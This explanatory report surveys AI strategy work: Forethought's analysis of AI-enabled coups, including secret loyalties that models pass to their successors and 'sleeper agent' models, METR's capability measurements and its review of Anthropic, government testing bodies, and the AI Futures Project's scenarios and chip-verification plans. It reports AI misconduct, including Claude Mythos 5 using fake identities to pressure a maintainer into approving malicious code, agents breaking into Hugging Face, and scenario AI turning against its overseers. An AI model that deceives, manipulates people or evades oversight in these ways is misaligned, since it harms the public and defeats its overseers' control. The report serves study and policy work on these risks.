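In the second, the head of an AI company replaces senior engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Each model builds the same loyalty into its successor, until one of them controls military robots that have passed every security test. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it.

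The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into the army's robots, or find weak points in a constitution. They may not need to control much of the army, because in the past a few battalions have been enough when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening.

The proposed safeguards address these three dangers. Developers should write rules that make AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They should have their models, training data and code audited for secret loyalties, and secure them even against their own senior executives. They should also share their most capable systems with several independent groups. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

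A leader who is already powerful could remove many of these safeguards. The paper acknowledges this, but argues that removing some of them requires more than one person's consent, and that people are less likely to attempt a coup if they never see a clear opportunity. This is a reasonable answer for oversight by a legislature, which a president cannot easily abolish, but a weaker one for a company's internal rules.

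Some of the advice also conflicts with other goals in AI strategy. Giving more groups access to the strongest systems creates more opportunities to steal or misuse them, including for the biological attacks that Righetti studied at GovAI. A single government project for all advanced AI might end a race between companies, but whoever controlled it would have no rival, so Forethought advises against it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

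The plotters' own AI might also be misaligned. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that a human coup would make an AI takeover easier, since the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it under control. *AI-enabled coups* accepts that such a coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself. If so, people who worry mainly about misalignment have good reason to support the same audits.

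The report does not estimate how likely these threats are. A commenter called Serhat raised this on Forethought's fundraising page, asking for evidence of the threats' relative likelihood and for a way to test the safeguards. The report calls the risk significant and says that countermeasures could make it very low. An official who can fund only one programme can compare Righetti's estimate of deaths from epidemics, however uncertain, with other public health risks, but cannot make a similar comparison for coups.

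### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (August 2025) is about futures in which humanity avoids extinction but ends up with much less than it could have had, for example under a permanent dictatorship. He argues that improving such futures may matter more than reducing the risk of extinction.

The model multiplies the chance that humanity survives the coming period by how good the future will be if it does. The scale for the future's value runs from 0% for extinction to 100% for the best future people could realistically achieve. A future worth 10% is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of that best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

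Suppose that the chance of survival is 80% and that the future after survival is worth 10% of the best possible future. The expected value is then 8%. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the same risk, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Nobody can do either completely, so comparing small steps is more useful. One extra percentage point of survival adds 0.1 points of expected value, and one extra point of quality adds 0.8.

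The figure for quality is low because MacAskill is concerned that even a rich and peaceful civilisation could make a moral mistake and lose most of what it might have achieved. For example, it might create huge numbers of digital minds and treat them badly without realising it. Forethought aims for "viatopia", its term for a state of the world from which people would be very likely to reach a very good future. It does not claim to know what the ideal society looks like.

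The best reply questions that 10%. Many people would prefer a decent future for certain to a coin toss between the best possible future and extinction, which means they value the decent future at more than 50% on MacAskill's scale. If someone values it at 90%, an extra percentage point of survival is worth slightly more than an extra point of quality, and the conclusion reverses. The result therefore depends mostly on a moral judgement that AI research cannot settle.

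The reply's other argument is practical: an improvement made now may not last, because later generations can repair a bad institution or undo a good one, whereas extinction is permanent. On the example's figures, work on survival is the better choice only if a percentage point of quality is more than eight times as hard to gain as a percentage point of survival. It could easily be that hard when the aim is as vague as greater moral diversity. The case for preventing a dictatorship that AI could keep in power indefinitely is much better, because the harm would last and the aim is specific.

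### Who has taken up the ideas

Most public information about Forethought's influence comes from Forethought itself. On its *Donate* page, Forethought says that its research has fed into AI companies' plans and that it advises staff at frontier companies, but it does not name the companies. It also says that its research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create a venture fund for AI safety.

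Forethought says 80,000 Hours told it that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' new ranking of the world's most pressing problems, which places extreme concentration of power second. This matters because people use the ranking to choose careers. The endorsement is not fully independent, though, because MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave Forethought a grant, wrote that its work on coups seemed "somewhat influential" and that important people at Anthropic and DeepMind thought highly of it, though he had not read much of it himself. The safety researcher Ethan Perez called Forethought one of the biggest influences on his own work.

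The research on intelligence explosions has the clearest public record. In the 2026 paper, Davidson, Eth and their co-authors use *r* to explain when AI progress would accelerate. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Davidson and Hadshar also helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence on advanced AI.

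Several companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, so anyone can check whether these contain the rules that Forethought asked for in its work on coups. Outsiders would still need the companies to say where the rules came from.

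## METR and the government institutes: measuring what AI can do

AI companies usually know what a new model can do months before anyone else, and most plans in AI strategy rely on that knowledge. Forethought's forecasts depend on figures for how much AI speeds up AI research, and Righetti's estimate of deaths from bioterrorism starts from the results of a laboratory trial. Outsiders can get this kind of information by testing released models or by persuading a company to open its records.

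METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does both. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 as a team inside another nonprofit, and it became independent the next year. It also investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Britain, the United States and the EU have their own bodies for testing or regulating models. The research group Epoch AI supplies much of the public data on compute and long-run trends.

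A new measurement can quickly change people's forecasts. In early November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The forecaster in the group who expected it soonest had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

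### Hours of human work

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. The tasks mostly involve software and AI research, and take people from a few seconds to many hours.

METR first has skilled people do the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one very slow attempt does not raise it too much. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. Models then try the same tasks, with no time limit and a generous allowance of tokens.

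For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to success against task length, with length on a scale where each step is a doubling. The formula is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

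Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. It would complete 80% of three-hour tasks, 67% of six-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for 12 hours. In METR's original paper, the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

The table uses METR's estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from the newsletter Understanding AI.

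| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every six months or slightly longer. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every four to five months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that already seemed much too low.

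### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it no longer has enough. When METR released a larger set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that the latest models could already do most of them (METR, 2026). Few of the tasks are very long, and for many of those METR has only guessed how long a person would take.

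As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. The bottom of that range is hardly an improvement on Claude Opus 4.5. The top is about three and a half doublings above the bottom, which would take around two years on the old trend.

The problem has got worse because the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The full title of METR's November 2026 capability update includes the warning that models "are getting harder to measure". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, devote one appendix to how they estimate difficulty and another to checking the time horizons. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive, since timing five engineers on a month-long task takes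 five months of skilled labour. METR also has limited capacity and warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models entirely.

Even a precise time horizon would be a poor measure of how useful a model is at work, because the tasks have clear goals and answers that METR can score, unlike much of an engineer's job. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Models were much weaker then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

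### Epoch AI's data on compute and trends

Epoch AI maintains public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, and estimates how much compute companies used to train each major model. Researchers throughout the field use its figures. Epoch also worked with METR on MirrorCode, a test that METR funded. Early results suggest that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take people weeks.

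Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can use it to compare models that never took the same tests, and to follow progress after the older tests have become too easy. To check whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI compares how well such data fit a straight line (a constant rate of progress), a line that bends once, and several curves that get steadily steeper. With only a few years of data, several of these can fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

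In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders cannot tell from public models and data how fast a company is moving internally, so Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so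 it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

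The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for METR's choices about how to analyse the scores. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier rate of progress may look slower than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

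The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that it had, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If total progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Lifland and colleagues used this figure in their forecasts.

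The interviews suggest some reasons for the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for the training run, and METR's own trial had shown how badly people judge how much AI speeds them up.

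### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors speed up. METR could say that it had relied on evidence it could not show, and it listed what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

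Those are the facts most needed in the debate over an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu, for example, had to guess how much compute companies use for research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is important if true, but readers can't check it themselves.

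Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how it speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also has sole control over what is redacted, and it benefits commercially from redacting more.

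METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. According to the public version, AI had sped up Anthropic's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

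The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. The public sentence did match Anthropic's best guess, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the models might be to that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

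METR had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

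### An evaluator that needs an invitation

METR can inspect a company only with that company's consent. Partway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR criticised redactions even though it acknowledges that doing so could affect its future access to companies. This is some evidence of independence, but outsiders cannot tell what an evaluator has decided not to ask for.

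The terms vary from one project to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions. In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees. Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that the team has six people and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the team's risk analysis. This is a clear improvement, but Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and could end it.

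Donors fund METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press. This limits one kind of pressure, but METR is not wholly independent of the companies, because they give it free access and tokens that a nonprofit would struggle to pay for. It uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. Job offers from the companies are another source of pressure. One member of METR's Anthropic team had discussed a role at the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

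Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra also thinks much of the talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to prove or disprove. The Anthropic study shows that publishing the evidence is hard when the best of it is a trade secret.

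A government could see such evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A specialist public body with the right to inspect company records would be a more permanent solution, but most existing bodies lack that right.

### Three public bodies

The British and American bodies are scientific institutes that work with companies by agreement, while the EU AI Office is part of a regulator. The table gives the most recent staff and budget figures that can be roughly compared, most of them from 2025.

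| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Science and technology ministry | Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST | European Commission |
| Mandate | Research and test the risks of advanced AI for the government | Test models for national security risks, develop voluntary standards | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, promote AI in Europe |
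| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Probably a few dozen | Over 125, most of them not testers |
| Budget | About £66 million a year | About $10 million a year | About €46.5 million in start-up funding |
| Power over companies | None, access is voluntary | None, access is voluntary | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines |

The staff figure for the US centre is inferred from its budget, which could not pay for many more specialists. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a mandate with more emphasis on competitiveness and foreign models. It has published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which it could download without permission.

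The British institute has eight or nine times as much money and has probably done more testing of frontier models than any other government body. Companies often let it test models before release. Its tests can go wrong. In one, according to Anthropic's account as reported in Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

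The EU AI Office has fewer people who can test models, but it has had legal powers of enforcement since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, including through access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

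The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This means an organisation like METR, which says it already gives the AI Office technical help, could in principle examine a model without the developer's invitation. That would solve much of the problem of needing developers' consent for models on sale in Europe. It might not help with unreleased models, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The scope of that exemption is debatable, but METR's finding at Anthropic depended partly on unreleased models.

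### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire such auditors and set up internal safety teams by the end of the month.

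This could make outside scrutiny normal at companies that have so far allowed little of it, but much depends on which evaluators they choose and on what terms. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Besides METR, it has engaged the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A firm that charges for audits has a reason to keep its client happy, and METR avoids this by refusing payment. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but they work to published standards and can face legal penalties for a bad audit.

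The White House plans to have minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The first auditors may therefore have to agree with each company on what to check.

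## The AI Futures Project: forecasts and a plan to delay superintelligence

The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and tests ideas by writing detailed scenarios. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to do forecasting at OpenAI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he recalled that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. The group also produced the forecast that followed METR's November study of Anthropic.

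A scenario describes, step by step, what companies, governments and AI systems do. Its writers have to decide who acts, what those people know and how their rivals respond, so they cannot just write that society adapts. Kokotajlo calls applying this method to policy proposals "scenario scrutiny", a term he discussed with Lawfare.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario has ten turning points, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Scenarios are therefore better for finding gaps in a plan than for judging how probable an outcome is. The group uses a separate forecasting model to estimate probabilities.

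### AI 2027

The group became famous with *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 based on trends, war games and advice from experts. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its coding in early 2027 and then its AI research. China steals one of its models. When staff find signs that a later model is working against them, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and regains control, but a handful of people end up with enormous power. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that millions of people have read the scenario, including Vice President Vance.

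In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their estimate was 70% to 90%, but they had dropped some of the older predictions, so the change does not show how much progress sped up.

The scenario correctly predicted that AI would take over much coding work in early 2026. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the group later measured a gap of about four months. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how well AI companies would protect their systems. Its largest numerical error was overestimating how much attention the public would pay to AI. The group graded its own predictions, and combining such different ones into a single figure for the pace of progress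 takes a lot of judgement, but most forecasts about AI are too vague to grade.

The title led many readers to think the authors expected AGI in 2027. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo did think 2027 was the most likely single year, but his median was 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later. A forecaster's median is the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is 2029, because that is when the total passes 50%. The AI Futures Project publicly corrected such misunderstandings in January 2026.

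### Why the forecasts moved both ways

The group's main forecast is for full coding automation, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its model projects the growth of "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and estimates how much of it full coding automation requires. The model also accounts for AI speeding up the research along the way.

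In December 2025 a new version of the model gave later dates, mainly because the authors now thought AI would help researchers less before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median became late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 these medians had moved earlier, to mid 2028 and mid 2030.

At that stage the model relied on METR's time horizons. METR had tested newer models on a better set of tasks, and horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his requirement for full coding automation from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on one-year tasks, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is a personal judgement about one model, and at his new doubling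 time it alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

His median of mid 2028 depends on the doublings getting faster, and people disagree about whether they will. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours suggests an 80% horizon of two or three hours. Getting from there to a year of work, about 2,000 hours, takes nearly ten doublings. At four months each, that would take a little over three years, until spring 2029.

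In August 2026 the group added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. In a simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

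The weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave a factor of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought its figures were too low. If the true value is 1.2, the same calculation gives a date a year later. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him about the same answer, but he chose the inputs to all of them. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that fit their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

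The August changes moved the dates only slightly earlier overall, and the team's medians for full coding automation ranged from 2027 to 2030. The group clarified that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a median of 2028 is not a prediction that governments will fail to slow AI down.

### AI 2040: a deal with China

Kokotajlo and Lifland published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead. They shared it early with the news site Axios, whose *First look* (2026) summed up their advice as slowing everything down. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* explains that the name comes from the group's private shorthand for different approaches to AGI. Plan A is an international deal, and Plan D is roughly today's race.

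The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the project's announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. With their deal, it arrives in 2040.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave four principles for the deal:

1. Buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion.
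2. Make AI companies publish nearly all their research.
3. Spread access to AI widely, so that no company or country gets far ahead.
4. Make the progress reversible, so that a collapse of the deal does not start an even faster race.

The story begins in the late 2020s, when the US government realises that it cannot control AI while the race continues. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of it but is not listed as an author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors have America make only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would and cheat when it suits them.

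China therefore needs a selfish reason to agree. In the story, its leaders worry about social disruption and cannot rule out an AI catastrophe. The United States also has better models and more compute, and its lead will grow once AI does the research, so a deal that keeps the two countries level is better for China than second place.

### Finding and inspecting the chips

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It starts with joint control of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make them. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check that they comply.

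Next, the two countries would locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of the chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, compares two ways to check that the chips stay where they should be. One is to have inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Countries could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in.

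The other way is for each chip to prove its location. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that a well-equipped government could extract the key from today's chips and have another device reply from the right place. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

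Under Plan A, both countries would then move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so each side would need to know what the other's chips are being used for as well as where they are. For this, the plan relies on devices that monitor the data passing between chips. The devices would take one or two years to get ready. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre. If these estimates are right, politics is a much bigger obstacle than cost.

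### How hidden chips limit the deal

The AI Futures Project assumes that China hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them to build a military AI in secret. It estimates that this secret effort would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion, which limits how long the deal can safely last.

The secret project is slow because it has little compute. In one branch of the scenario it has the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while open AI research uses about 100 million. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, which is a simplification, the secret project would work about 14 times more slowly with a two-hundredth of the compute. If the deal began in 2030, when an open project needed one more year to reach superintelligence, the secret one would get there in 2044. With twice as many hidden chips it would take ten years and finish in 2040, the year the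 scenario's pause ends. Small errors in the 98.5% estimate can therefore shift the finish date by years.

Publishing research makes the threat from a secret project worse, because the project can read it too. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak this way. It accepts this because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and it thinks regulators make better decisions when outside scientists can see the evidence. To limit the damage, it wants most improvement to come from larger training runs, which a project with few chips cannot copy.

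Two other things limit how long the deal can last. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on a few scattered machines, and no inspector could find them all. Arms control agreements also tend to break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two years before the United States left. Alexander concludes that the two governments should finish what they need to do within a decade or two.

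### Raising the ceiling

From the early 2030s, the two countries therefore set a shared ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together in steps, rather than stopping AI for good. Existing companies still train the models and sell them around the world, but only from the inspected data centres.

In the mid-2030s the countries pause AI development once AI matches the best human experts. These systems work on alignment under strict monitoring and physical security, so that humans can use their research without fully trusting them. Around 2040, once people are confident that alignment works, AI takes final control of a few decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans keep running ordinary government, and the move to superintelligence begins. If alignment is still unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue, but the hidden chips make a long extension dangerous.

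Even with this slowdown, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend" from the wealth that AI produces. Kokotajlo expects people to be rich but finds the social changes much harder to predict.

### Objections and replies

The story relies on unusually wise decisions in Washington. Alexander defends the plan as a minimum standard, which lets voters ask whether a politician's own proposal would lead to a better outcome. He also says the authors hope that very accurate AI forecasters will help politicians make good decisions. Those forecasters would arrive too late to help with the hardest decision, which is to make the deal.

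The authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even then, which leaves a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He still supports it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

A reader of the Plan A announcement argued that politicians would take over the AI companies before considering a deal with China. AI companies are unpopular, US law gives the president wide powers over industry, and the candidate with the simplest answer often wins. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. Plan A gives reasons to avoid nationalisation, since Kokotajlo thinks a monopoly on advanced AI would be terrible whether a company or a president held it, but those reasons do not make nationalisation less likely.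 Nationalisation could also ruin the plan, because a president who controlled all of America's advanced AI would have less reason to share it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by a critic of the plan, argues among other objections that China may not think it is losing. China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, and the critic puts America's lead in AI at only about eight months. Kokotajlo replied that this would weaken China's reason to agree but strengthen America's, because whoever is falling behind wants a deal more. That is a fair answer if both governments can see who is behind, but if both expect to win, neither will agree to a tie.

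The critic also complains that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The president phones Xi Jinping, and "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other" until Xi agrees. Kokotajlo said the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even this version would be better than the present situation. He may be right, but a government will want to know the rules before it lets a rival inspect its data centres.

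Those rules matter even more because of how the plan discourages cheating. Under the plan's "mutually assured compute destruction", each country could destroy the other's AI compute, knowing that its own would be destroyed in return. Without this, a collapse of the deal would restart the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. The critic points out that radar can detect a nuclear missile, whereas experts would argue about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. This is a serious weakness, since deterrence works badly when nobody can be sure what would trigger it. A country whose economy depended less on AI might also gain from destroying everyone's chips.

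The last objection is that governments could watch almost everything people do if most of the economy runs on AI in monitored data centres. The plan lets some AI services keep no records of what users ask, but the critic calculates that it guarantees this for only a tiny share of computing. It also bans new advanced models that people could run on their own machines. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. He added that Plan A would still work fairly well without the ban and with far more private use, which suggests that changes to the plan could fix much of this problem.

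### Slowing down at home first

In *AI 2040*, the deal with China comes before serious regulation in the United States. The authors soon changed the order. In late July more than a thousand AI company employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed on 5 August, after less than a week of work. It offers four tentative options, starting with the simplest:

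1. Pause all improvement of the most capable models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% to make AI more capable.
3. Let companies use AI in their research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
4. Have independent assessors estimate the risk from each company, and set a legal limit on it.

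The second option needs a way to tell safety research from other research, which is hard because many projects are both. The authors would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. The idea is clever, but the authors admit that companies may keep their most relevant systems out of safety experiments to avoid revealing how they work.

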